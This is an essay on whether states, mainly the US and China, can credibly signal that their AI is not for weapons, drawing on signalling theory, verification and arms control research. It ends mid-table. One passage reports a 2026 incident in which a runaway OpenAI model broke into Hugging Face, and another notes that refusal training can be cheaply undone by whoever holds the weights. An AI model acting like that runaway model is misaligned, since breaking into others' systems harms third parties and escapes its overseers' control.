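# Reassurance and transparency in advanced AI: can a state show that its AI is not meant for weapons?

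## What would a state have to show?

Reassurance, in international relations, is the effort to convince a rival that one does not intend to attack or coerce it. States have attempted it with troops, missiles and nuclear reactors. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes reassurance difficult because the most capable systems are general. The same model can answer a patient's questions, write software, search for new drugs and help an engineer design weapons. A government that studies a rival's frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can get a fair idea of what the model can do but a much poorer idea of what the rival wants it for. The states with the most at stake are the United States and China, and in the United States mainly private companies build the technology.

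In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said a new dialogue between the two countries was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Ten days later, back from a summit in Shenzhen, he said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These steps do not settle whether either side has reason to believe the other, a problem much older than AI.

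### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's effort to make itself safer unintentionally makes another less safe. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) takes this definition from the political scientist Robert Jervis and applies it to dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications.

Suppose a laboratory in state A trains a model to discover drugs. The model has to predict how a molecule will act on a protein, how toxic it will be, and how a chemist could make it. The laboratory uses the toxicity prediction to discard dangerous candidates, but someone who wanted a nerve agent would use it to select them. State B's intelligence service sees the chips the laboratory buys, the chemists it hires and perhaps a paper or two, but none of this reveals whether the laboratory is discarding toxic molecules or keeping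 them. A benign state, which seeks only its own security, would make much the same purchases as a hostile state, which would exploit an advantage.

B may think that A is probably innocent and still respond. Suppose, for illustration, that B puts the chance of a weapons programme at one in ten. A programme that caught B unprepared would do it 100 units of harm, while precautions that would prevent the harm (a design effort of its own, export restrictions, more spying) would burden it by 5 units. Doing nothing carries an expected loss of 10, so B takes the precautions. A notices B's new design effort, goes through the same reasoning and moves its laboratory behind a fence, which B takes as confirmation. To break the loop, A would have to bring B's estimate below one in twenty, though not to zero.

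Kot's example is the US decision in October 2022 to restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. US officials said the controls were aimed at China's military modernisation, including its work on nuclear weapons, but some analysts saw an attempt to stop China from becoming an economic equal. Chinese scholars recognise the pattern too. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued in May 2026 that China and the United States may both end up less safe by racing for a technological lead, and that they could avoid this by agreeing on common guardrails.

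The fear can also be specific. The *New York Times* reviewed more than 100 studies by Chinese civilian and military researchers. According to a Bulgarian summary of its report, *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети*, some of the researchers worry that better American AI could help US forces find and destroy China's nuclear missiles, weakening its ability to strike back. Worries about the vulnerability of its smaller arsenal could in turn make Beijing unwilling to accept limits on that arsenal. This is a second-hand account of what researchers write, and Chinese leaders may not share their view, but American reassurance would have to change beliefs of this kind.

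### Reassurance and its instruments

Ngô Di Lân, in a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes reassurance as credibly signalling benign intentions. To relate it to deterrence, he cites the strategist Thomas Schelling's remark that a threat to shoot a man if he takes another step works only if the man also believes he will be safe if he stops. Reassurance is hard to make credible because a hostile state can say anything a benign one can. Theorists therefore look for costly signals, acts that would require too great a sacrifice from a state with other intentions.

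Four kinds of measure come up constantly in this connection, and writers often run them together.

A transparency measure makes information public. For example, a laboratory in state A publishes what its model can do, or A's government publishes its policy on military AI. State B then has to decide for itself how far to trust that information.

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step such as notification, data exchange or a hotline that lowers suspicion without limiting weapons. For instance, a state might tell its rival before starting a very large training run. CBMs are usually reciprocal, whereas transparency can be one-sided. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes CBMs as voluntary, non-binding measures that reduce opacity and help rivals communicate, and it counts the September agreement among them. The dialogue and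 the incident channel would not restrain AI work in either country or change the balance between the two, and they have no enforcement mechanism.

Verification means checking, by technical means or inspection, that a declared fact is true or a promise has been kept. For example, B's inspectors visit the laboratory, or B uses satellites to look for undeclared data centres.

Arms control limits weapons or their use. States can agree to it without verification by signing a ban and taking each other's word. A state can also accept verification without arms control by inviting inspectors to confirm a declaration that limits nothing. As AsiaOne reports it, the November understanding on human involvement limits conduct, but Bessent described no way to check compliance.

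The measures also address different fears. A hotline is for emergencies. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), US and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. A working hotline could help a great deal in those minutes, but it would do very little for state B, which wants to know what a laboratory has been doing for the past two years.

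### Four claims a rival would want shown

B's suspicion of the drug-discovery model contains four separate doubts. To remove them all, A would have to show the following, in rising order of difficulty:

1. Capability: this model cannot do a given harmful thing.
2. Use: nobody is using this model for weapons.
3. Completeness: there is no other, hidden model.
4. Permanence: none of this will change later.

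A can let B test the capability claim directly. Chemists whom B trusts can ask the model how to make a nerve agent and look at the answer, without having to judge anybody's motives. They may still miss an ability that better testers would have found. A larger problem is that the claim may not be true. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which discusses how the United States could bind itself not to threaten other nations' survival with AI, points out that dangerous abilities may emerge as a by-product of general ability. A developer who wanted to guarantee their absence would have to remove or suppress them deliberately. So although the capability claim is the easiest to check, A probably can't make it about its most capable models, which frighten rivals most.

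The evidence for the use claim lies in how people behave. The laboratory may keep honest records of every query, but the records sit on A's computers, and A can copy the model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) to a military network whose records B will never see. It doesn't help much if the model refuses requests about weapons. Patell and Guest note that whoever has the weights can cheaply undo the training that produces such refusals, and the state under suspicion is the party most likely to have them. They also point out that an AI system may contribute to a scientific discovery with an entirely civilian purpose, and weapons designers may later use the discovery without using the AI. B could not detect this from the records even if it could read all of them.

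To show completeness, a state must prove that it has no undisclosed systems anywhere on a large territory. However thoroughly B examines the drug-discovery model, it learns nothing about a model that A has not mentioned. Patell and Guest say a rival must believe that no unknown systems exist, in addition to its beliefs about known ones. They suggest that showing this might mean tracking large amounts of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, to rule out secret data centres. They call such tracking "relatively invasive", which understates how intrusive it is to let a rival follow a country's computing.

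Permanence is the hardest thing to show because an inspection cannot establish what a state will do in the future. Governments lose office, and leaders who remain can change their minds. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem, where a state's "type" is its hidden disposition to exploit an advantage. They add that a rival may expect this disposition to worsen as the state nears dominance. AI adds another difficulty because today's models help build their successors, and a guarantee about one generation does not automatically carry over to the next.

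The claims depend on one another. Evidence that a declared model cannot design weapons loses most of its value if an undeclared one can, and evidence for the first three claims is only as valuable as the time the fourth provides. But a rival does not need certainty. In terms of the arithmetic above, A has to get B under its threshold and keep it there. Much of the alarm about AI concerns a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Patell and Guest argue that a rival may doubt whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use it. Each doubt reduces what Washington has to show. The assurance might also have to last only until the rival catches up or finds another source of strength.

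### Brundage's conditions for "benignness"

*Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, a 2024 paper by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, defines the task as demonstrating that an AI system, or an organisation that develops or deploys one, is not a significant danger to third parties. It lists four things in which outsiders should have high confidence, and these only partly match the claims above.

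| What outsiders should be confident of | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|
| The developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, enable others to cause one, or guard its technology so badly that thieves can | Capability, in part |
| Its statements about how it evaluates and reduces risks are complete and accurate | Capability |
| Its statements about the uses of its technology, and the restrictions on them, are complete and accurate | Use |
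| It is not planning deliberate harm, and a change of plan would show early enough for others to act | Use and permanence |

The table has no separate row for completeness, but Brundage addresses it when he argues that governments need effective oversight of compute. Without that oversight, he expects competing governments and militaries to remain under suspicion even after they have shown that some of their projects are benign. He also proposes a worldwide system of rewards for whistleblowers to address two kinds of deception. A laboratory could mislead its auditors by choosing which model they see, or someone could build a secret data centre from black-market chips.

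A state would have to show that a rival could see a change in its plans in time to respond. This is a less demanding and more useful requirement than a promise that the plans will never change, which a worried rival might want. If state B could count on a year's notice that state A's laboratory had turned to weapons, it could put off most of its precautions, but with only a day's notice it could put off none.

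The condition about accidents and theft covers more than intentions. A state with no hostile plans fails it if its companies guard their weights poorly, which matters to rivals because a stolen model is dangerous whatever its first owner wanted. Brundage's definition is deliberately narrow in other ways. It leaves out economic harm, so meeting it would not reassure a country that fears losing its markets to another's AI. He also concedes that a military might learn to signal benignness and then choose not to, because it wants to look threatening or keep its freedom of action. In 2024 he judged that no pre-release testing of a commercial model had come close to the standard.

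### Whether a company's conduct counts as the state's

Brundage's conditions apply to whoever develops or deploys the AI, usually a company, whereas a rival government is worried about a country. Patell and Guest give three reasons why this difference matters less than it seems. First, governments buy from companies. In 2025, the US Department of Defense made awards with a ceiling of 200 million dollars to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Second, the ties between governments and companies may grow closer as the technology becomes more important. Third, even where the ties are loose, a rival may believe they are close.

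There is evidence for the last of these from AlphaGo, a system that played the board game Go. Built by the Google subsidiary DeepMind, it defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie at Wuzhen in China the following year, as Lawfare recounts. In a Columbia University doctoral thesis, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025), Wenquan Xiao studied the Chinese military's reaction using more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. Xiao used the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining comparable cases that the event did not affect. After AlphaGo's release, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wrote significantly more about military AI than the comparison predicted. Xiao calls this a "Sputnik moment" for China. A close reading of the texts supported the finding, and in a passage that Patell and Guest quote,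 Chinese military researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities".

The thesis counts publications, which show what military researchers thought worth writing about, not what the PLA built. It also rests on one episode. But that episode is informative about reassurance, because a company's demonstration of AlphaGo, which had no military purpose, served as a signal even though Washington had sent none.

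Americans read Chinese companies in a similar way. Kot explains that the habit is hard to break because outsiders know that the more a state can direct private firms, the more easily it can press them to hand over civilian technology for military use. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined the Chinese military's AI-related procurement. It found that eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most awards were state-owned enterprises or research institutions tied to the defence sector. US officials should give this some weight when they assess an ordinary Chinese software firm, though vendors outside the traditional defence industry do win contracts.

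Accidents can also make it hard to tell a company's actions from a state's. In 2026 a runaway OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face did not know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes Stella Biderman, director of the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, as saying that the same break-in by a Chinese model "would be considered an act of cyberwarfare". Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure.

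A government that wants to reassure a rival has to answer for firms that it may not control. Washington cannot easily promise what OpenAI's next model will do. Beijing has more power over its companies and could make such a promise with more authority, but that power also leads Americans to doubt that the companies are civilian.

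## What makes a signal of peaceful intent believable?

Trump and Xi gave up very little when they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, so neither country learns much from the agreement. Signalling theory explains how someone with private information can convince a listener who knows that other people in the same position would lie. The economist Michael Spence developed it in the 1970s using the example of education. An employer can learn something from a worker's degree even if it taught nothing useful, as long as weaker workers would find it too hard to get one.

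In international relations, a signal is separating if a benign state will send it and a hostile state will not, so an observer can tell the two apart. If both kinds of state send it, they "pool", and the observer learns nothing from the signal about which kind sent it. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a credible signal need not disadvantage an honest sender, as long as it would disadvantage a dishonest one.

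### Four kinds of cost

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to make a signal costly. Sinking costs means spending something at the outset that the leader cannot recover, such as the money it takes to mobilise troops. Tying hands means arranging to suffer later for breaking one's word, for example by making a public promise that voters or allies would punish the leader for breaking. Scholars call that punishment audience costs. Fearon analysed a game for each method. In equilibrium, when no player can do better by changing course alone, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands.

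The sender of a signal bears sunk costs immediately, whatever it does later, and tied-hands costs later, only if it breaks its word. These costs differ in when they fall and whether they depend on the sender's later actions, and Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds the two remaining combinations. Installment costs fall later, whatever the sender does. For example, a country that builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend its host pays for construction upfront and also takes on years of maintenance. Reducible costs fall immediately, but the sender can recover them by following through. During the Cuban missile crisis, John F. Kennedy evacuated the families of US personnel at Guantanamo, which was an immediate burden but would have made a war less costly.

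A CSET brief applies the four kinds to AI, and Quek measured how far each one makes people believe a threat.

| Kind of cost | When it falls | CSET's example from AI | Average credibility (0 to 6) at a cost of 0, 2 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens | Large investments in test facilities | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, if the sender breaks its word | Public commitments to test AI models | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
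| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Sustained verification; accounting for chips in data centres | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
| Reducible | Now, with a refund for keeping one's word | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

The scores come from 1,707 American adults whom Quek recruited online in December 2017. Each read that Country X was threatening war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. They learned what the threat had cost X, or would cost it, on a scale from 0 ("costless") to 10 ("extremely costly"), then rated how likely X was to carry it out. A cost of 2 made the threat more credible than a cost of 0 only if the cost was reducible. Quek suggests that people find it reasonable to expect a sender to follow through if that is how it gets its money back. The result for the other three kinds of cost fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted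 signal can reveal a lack of resolve. A cost of 10 did raise credibility, although the gain with installment costs was small and could have been chance.

The survey respondents judged imaginary countries, with no history to consider. They were also judging threats, so the results don't apply directly to promises of restraint.

### Why a large payment does not reassure

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the difference. Suppose state A wants its rival B to calm down. If A is benign, a calm rival is worth 10 to it, because A saves on defence and keeps its trade. If A is hostile, a calm rival is worth 40, because B will leave A alone until A can exploit its lead. A can send a signal, and B will relax if the signal is convincing.

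| What the signal costs | Benign state's net gain | Hostile state's net gain | Who would send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to either state | 2 | 32 | Both |
| 12 to either state | −2 | 28 | Only the hostile state |
| 4 to the benign state, 45 to the hostile one | 6 | −5 | Only the benign state |
| 29 to the benign state, 70 to the hostile one | −19 | −30 | Neither |

No flat payment can distinguish the peaceful state from the hostile one. Both would pay less than 10 to get B to relax, but only the hostile state would pay between 10 and 40. If B understood this, it would take a payment of 12 as a sign of hostility and refuse to relax, so neither state would make it.

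A payment that is the same for every state can make a threat believable. Suppose a state that really would fight for a territory values it at 40 and a bluffer values it at 10. A payment of 12 separates them, because only the first would pay it. The state with more to gain is always willing to pay more. In a territorial dispute that is the honest state, but in reassurance it is the liar, so a government can't show that its AI is peaceful simply by spending a lot of money on saying so. Patell and Guest reach a similar conclusion about a decisive strategic advantage. They expect signals that only convey information to be poor at distinguishing restrained states from aggressive ones, because an aggressive state may expect such large gains that it will send the same signals and wait.

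A needs a signal that a hostile state would lose more by sending than a benign one would. Suppose A closes the only plant where it could turn a toxic molecule into thousands of shells. A benign state has little use for the plant and loses 4, while a hostile state loses a weapons programme it values at 45. Only the benign state will close the plant, so the closure reassures B.

But if the plant also makes pesticides and medicines, either state loses a further 25 by closing it. The benign state would then lose 29 in total, far more than the 10 it would gain, so it keeps the plant open just as the hostile state does, and B learns nothing from the refusal. In this example, a benign state would close the plant only if the lost civilian gains came to 6 or less. General-purpose AI often resembles the second plant more than the first.

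Reducible costs offer another way to make the burden unequal. If A hands over a deposit of 45 and loses it only by breaking its promise, an honest A pays almost nothing, while a dishonest A loses more than the 40 it could gain. Tied hands work the same way, with reputation as the deposit. Patell and Guest argue that, for reassurance about powerful AI, the deposit would have to exceed what even a very aggressive government expected to gain from a decisive advantage. They doubt that ordinary audience costs come close.

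### How far a signal should change a rival's mind

Few real signals separate states perfectly. Some hostile states will pay for a disguise and some benign ones won't trouble to send the signal, so B has to ask how much more often benign states send it than hostile ones. Bayes' rule turns the answer into a new belief. If *p* is B's belief that A is benign before the signal, *b* the share of benign states that would send it, and *h* the share of hostile states that would, then

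belief after the signal = *pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*h*).

Suppose state B thinks there is an even chance that state A is benign. If 95% of benign states and 80% of hostile ones would send a particular signal, receiving it from A raises B's estimate only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. Most diplomatic assurances are probably about this weak. If only 10% of hostile states would send the signal, B's estimate rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or 90%.

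With the weak signal, one in twenty benign states would stay silent, compared with one in five hostile states, so silence lowers B's belief that a state is benign from 50% to 20%. Governments therefore have a reason to keep issuing assurances that convince nobody, because stopping would raise suspicion.

How strong a signal has to be depends on how likely B already thinks a weapons programme is. In the security dilemma example above, B put the chance at 10% and would drop its precautions below 5%. The weak signal lowers the chance only to about 8.6%, so B keeps its precautions, while the strong one lowers it to a little over 1%. Any signal that benign states send slightly more than twice as often as hostile ones would be enough here. But if B starts at 50%, the strong signal still leaves a 9.5% chance of hostility, and B keeps its precautions. A second, independent signal of the same strength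 would reduce that to about 1%. Independent signals are hard to get, though, since a government willing to fake one signal is likely to fake the next.

### Small steps, and gestures too dangerous to make

A gesture large enough to convince a rival may be too dangerous to make, because a state that scraps the weapons it would need for an attack may also weaken its defence. The political scientist Evan Montgomery made this argument in 2006, and Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe it as a "Goldilocks problem". When states are frightened, convincing gestures are too risky even for benign ones, but when they feel safe, the gestures carry so little risk that hostile states can copy them.

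Andrew Kydd's answer is to change the size of the gesture. In the model he published in 2000 and developed in a 2005 book, two states meet twice, and each time they choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. A benign state likes mutual cooperation best, while a hostile state would rather defect while the other cooperates. Neither knows which kind it has met. Both kinds lose equally if exploited, but only a hostile state gains by exploiting the other, so it gives up something by cooperating that a benign state does not. The first meeting's stakes can therefore be set so that they should be low enough for a benign state to risk cooperating and high enough that a hostile one would defect.

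The payoffs Yoder and Haynes used to test the model illustrate this. In the second round, a benign player receives $1 if both cooperate, 67 cents for defecting against a cooperator, 33 cents if both defect, and nothing for cooperating against a defector. A hostile player instead receives $1 for defecting against a cooperator and 67 cents if both cooperate, with the other payoffs unchanged. The first-round payoffs are the same amounts multiplied by some factor, so the highest may be more or less than $1. Suppose each player believes there is a one-in-three chance that the other is benign.

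- By cooperating in the first round, a hostile player gives up a third of that round's top prize, whatever the other player does. In return it passes as benign. If the other player really is benign, it can collect $1 in the second round instead of 33 cents, which is worth about 22 cents on average. It will fake cooperation only if the first round's top prize is below about 67 cents.
- A benign player that cooperates gains a third of the prize if the other is benign and loses a third if the other is hostile, an average loss of one ninth. In return it finds a partner for the second round in one case out of three, which is also worth about 22 cents. It will take the risk for any top prize up to about $2.

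When the first stake is between 67 cents and $2, only benign players cooperate. Kydd concludes that benign states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", because lower trust only requires smaller first stakes. That is right in principle, but the range narrows quickly as trust falls. If each player thinks there is a one in ten chance that the other is benign, the same calculation gives a range of only 20 to 25 cents. Governments can't size their gestures that precisely, so Montgomery's problem returns in practice when trust is very low.

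Yoder and Haynes ran the game with 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, in a Purdue University laboratory. They varied the odds that a partner was benign (one in three, one in two or two in three) and the stakes of the first round, from one-fifth to twice those of the second. Kydd's mechanism did operate. Benign pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were moderate. Benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes but nearly 85% at the highest, and participants trusted cooperative signals more when the stakes were higher.

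But the effects were much smaller than the model predicts. When the odds of a benign partner were one in three, two benign players still ended in conflict 60 to 80% of the time, at stakes for which the model predicts far more cooperation. In Kydd's theory, initial distrust should not prevent reassurance, but it made reassurance considerably harder for these players. They also knew the payoffs and the exact odds and could play again after a bad round, advantages that governments lack.

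In 1962, during the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a scheme of small steps called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side would announce a modest concession, carry it out on schedule without waiting for a bargain, and invite the other to respond in kind. It would keep enough weapons throughout to deter an attack, and would make larger concessions if the rival reciprocated. Small steps keep the state taking them safe, but in Kydd's model hostile states readily copy steps that are too small. How much a rival can learn from such a scheme therefore depends on whether the concessions grow into ones that a hostile state would refuse to make.

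Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions are the usual test case. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million men without asking for anything in return. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have had much more to lose from such a cut than one that was not. Kydd applied his theory to Gorbachev, and Alan Collins's *Reply* (1999) revisits an article in which he had considered Gorbachev alongside Osgood's scheme. Sebastian Rosato doubts that reassurance went so far, arguing in a 2021 book that the United States and the Soviet Union went on mistrusting each other and competing for advantage even as the Cold War ended. Both accounts may be partly right, since a state can be reassured enough to cut its defence budget while still mistrusting its rival.

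### Whether intentions can be known at all

Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that great powers can never be confident of one another's intentions, by which he means their plans for threatening or using force. He gave his reasons in an International Security policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans against a major rival, and they can lie about them. A country's character is also a poor guide, because historians with the archives open still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union were seeking security or domination, and a state that wants only security may decide to get it by destroying a rival.

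Rosato argues that a state's conduct is also weak evidence of its intentions. Great powers rarely disarm much, partly because doing so could leave them vulnerable. At the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, governments could not tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. International institutions have seldom required members to renounce force, and powerful states break the rules anyway. Even threatening behaviour is hard to interpret, because a peaceful state may try to look dangerous to deter attack. A state's plans can also change. Rosato concludes that the United States and China will compete fiercely if China completes its rise, whatever they tell each other.

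Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) answered him in the same journal with *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* As Yoder and Haynes summarise their other work, Charles Glaser and Kydd argue that uncertainty does not justify assuming the worst. Suspicion also has drawbacks, as the security dilemma shows, and a highly uncertain state may run less risk by trying cooperation. A rational government also cannot ignore evidence just because it is incomplete. Yoder and Haynes call offensive realism, which holds that states should assume the worst about each other, "demonstrably incoherent" as a theory of rational behaviour, though after their own experiment they think it may describe how people actually behave.

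Much of the dispute is over what "confident" means. Rosato makes a strong case that no government can be sure of another's plans. But state B's estimate of the danger only has to fall below its threshold, and nothing in Rosato's list rules out a large enough drop. His argument applies better to governments that would abandon their precautions only if they were certain, and some may require certainty if an AI lead threatened their survival.

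Yoder's 2026 article argues that reassurance is possible but systematically harder than showing resolve, partly because the usual reassuring acts burden honest states too. A state that cuts its army becomes more vulnerable to third countries as well as to its rival. An arms agreement or a trade relationship is evidence of a state's intentions only if it favours the other side, since a hostile state would also sign one that favoured itself. A state can support the international order that its rival prefers, but even a friendly state may leave the expense to others. In the late nineteenth century, Britain struggled to tell whether the United States, a rising power with high tariffs, shared its wish for open trade.

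Honest states that hold back for reasons like these look the same as hostile ones. It can also be unclear what an unfriendly act is about, and Yoder notes that hostile states will try to claim that such acts are about something the other side hardly cares about. A government that keeps foreign visitors out of an AI laboratory can cite trade secrets whether or not it has weapons to hide.

### How people read signals

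The discussion so far has been about what Yoder and Haynes call objective credibility, which is how much more often benign states send a signal than hostile ones do. They distinguish it from subjective credibility, which is how much the signal changes the minds of the people receiving it. A signal can be objectively credible without changing minds. In a 2016 experiment, Quek assigned participants high or low resolve and let them pay to back up a threat. Those with high resolve paid more often, so payment was evidence of resolve. But the participants who received the threats gave way equally often whether or not the sender had paid.

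Whether people believe a signal of peaceful intent also depends on what they already think of the sender. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *Price of Peace*, used survey experiments on the nuclear deal with Iran to study how people respond to costly signals of reassurance. The people who needed reassurance least changed their minds most, while those who were already suspicious discounted the signal, so it drove opinion further apart. This pattern is motivated scepticism, in which people accept evidence that suits their general outlook and look for faults in the rest. Bayes' rule alone does not explain it, because two observers who agree on how often hostile states send a signal should both move towards trust, even if they start far apart. The suspicious people presumably put that frequency higher and think a hostile Iran would have signed too.

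Leaders and their advisers may look at different evidence. In a 2014 book, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how British governments judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. She argued that political leaders relied heavily on personal impressions of their counterparts and on information that fitted their own theories, while intelligence services concentrated on the adversary's military capabilities. A summit in Shenzhen might therefore change a president's view of China considerably but have little effect on the view of the agency that counts China's chips and data centres.

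Most of the experiments have used students or members of the public, and officials might respond differently. According to Quek, a 2018 study by Yarhi-Milo, Jonathan Renshon and Joshua Kertzer found that an elite sample responded to costly signals much as a national sample did. Like Quek's own experiments, that study dealt with threats, so it is only indirect evidence about reassurance.

Audience costs should be the least burdensome way for an honest government to reassure a rival, because the government faces them only if it breaks its promise. It is less clear whether anyone would impose them. Yoder reviews experiments in which people judged leaders who went back on their word. Some found that the public punishes a broken assurance less than a broken threat, and others found no punishment at all. Voters tend to value a reputation for toughness, and a leader who drops a promise of restraint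 to a foreign rival may look tough. Allies might punish the breach instead, but only if they disapproved of the change and had another partner to turn to. An ally that shared US suspicion of China would have little reason to object if the United States broke a promise to China about AI.

Kydd has suggested that a leader could tie his hands by publicly adopting a pacifist ideology. As Yoder observes, this would also constrain the leader in dealing with every other country, including dangerous ones. Even for threats, the historical evidence that tying hands works is thin. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Quek quotes, examined a dozen great-power crises and found "little evidence" that audience costs played a crucial part in any of them. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states avoid tying their hands. A government that tied its hands over AI would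 therefore be doing something unusual, which its rival might count in its favor. But the officials who decide on precautions are often the most suspicious people in a government, and the Iran experiments suggest they would be the hardest to persuade.

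## Why is general-purpose AI hard to tell apart from weapons work?

A benign state could reassure a rival by closing a plant that only a hostile state would need. This works when weapons work is separate from civilian work, and in AI it often isn't. But dual use alone can't explain why AI is difficult. Governments have signed agreements on ships, aircraft, rockets and nuclear fuel, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that every modern arms control deal has limited something with a civilian use. They propose that the difficulty depends on two properties that vary from one technology to another.

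### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell civilian from military use of a technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four things. The first is physical form. A battleship's heavy guns and armour set it apart from a cargo ship, but some lethal microbes also have peaceful uses and are visible only under a microscope. The second is whether military and civilian developers use the same equipment and methods, and the third is whether armed forces deploy the product in a recognisable way. The fourth is how quickly someone could convert the civilian version to military use, because slow conversion gives an observer more time to notice.

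Integration is how widely a technology is used across an economy and its armed forces. Technologies that are cheap to adopt and have many uses spread furthest. A technology's military and civilian use can differ widely. Armoured vehicles are widespread in armies but rare in civilian life. Chemical weapons are confined to a few specialised units, while the chemical industry supplies most of the economy.

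If military and civilian uses look alike, a rival needs more intelligence or closer inspections to detect cheating. Vaynman and Volpe treat this as a detection problem. Integration of military and civilian technology creates a disclosure problem, because inspectors learn more than they need to check compliance. Suppose two states ban armed drones, and inspectors visit a factory that makes drones for farmers. They might learn the weaknesses of other military drones that share parts with the farm drones. They would also find out how many drones the country could build in wartime and which factories to bomb. They could even learn the design of a commercially valuable battery.

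### Why a state may refuse inspectors

The idea that inspections can reveal too much comes from Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). They ask why states spend enormous sums on arms when an agreement would leave both sides better off. Fear of secret cheating only partly explains this, because a state could dispel that fear by allowing inspections.

In their model, one state has promised not to arm and another is watching. Call them A and B. In each period A can secretly spend *k* on arming, with a chance λ of succeeding. If the attempt fails, B has a chance τ of detecting it. Success would leave A better off by *G* than it would be if the deal collapsed. By keeping the deal the two states together save *S*, the expense of an arms race or a war, and B can offer A up to that amount as a reward. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future gains, A will keep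 its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the reward A should expect to lose by cheating, since B ends the deal if it detects an attempt or sees the finished weapons. The right side is what A should expect to gain. With invented values of 10 for *S*, 50 for *G* and 1 for *k*, B has to detect at least a third of failed attempts if each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, and at least seven-eighths if the chance is one in five. A state that can arm quickly is therefore much harder to trust.

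B may be able to tell from satellites and spies whether A is arming. If not, A can admit inspectors, but what the inspectors learn about A's bases and factories could help B win a war. Beyond some level of access, B would do better by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the deal, so A will not allow that much access. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. A deal is possible only if B can be satisfied with less access than would endanger A. In their model, if inspections revealed only whether A was arming, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

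Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections because nobody could build one unnoticed. They did not limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers and only inspectors could have kept track of what it made. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material were.

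The United States and the Soviet Union got around the problem in the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. US officials first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then decided they couldn't accept them on US territory. They instead proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could detect a banned missile leaving the site without revealing the design of permitted ones.

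A state that has suspended its weapons programmes can still look as if it is hiding weapons, as Iraq did. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both hid the weapons programmes and guarded him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior US officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, but this was an unsafe inference because the buildings held more than one kind of secret. It would be just as unsafe to infer weapons work from an AI laboratory's refusal to admit inspectors, since the laboratory would have other secrets to protect.

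### Twenty-four technologies and a dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe tested their two properties, distinguishability and integration, on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in modern times. Some technologies changed over the years, so the data set has 29 episodes. They scored each technology on both properties, then looked at whether states had agreed to limit it and how states checked those limits.

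| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
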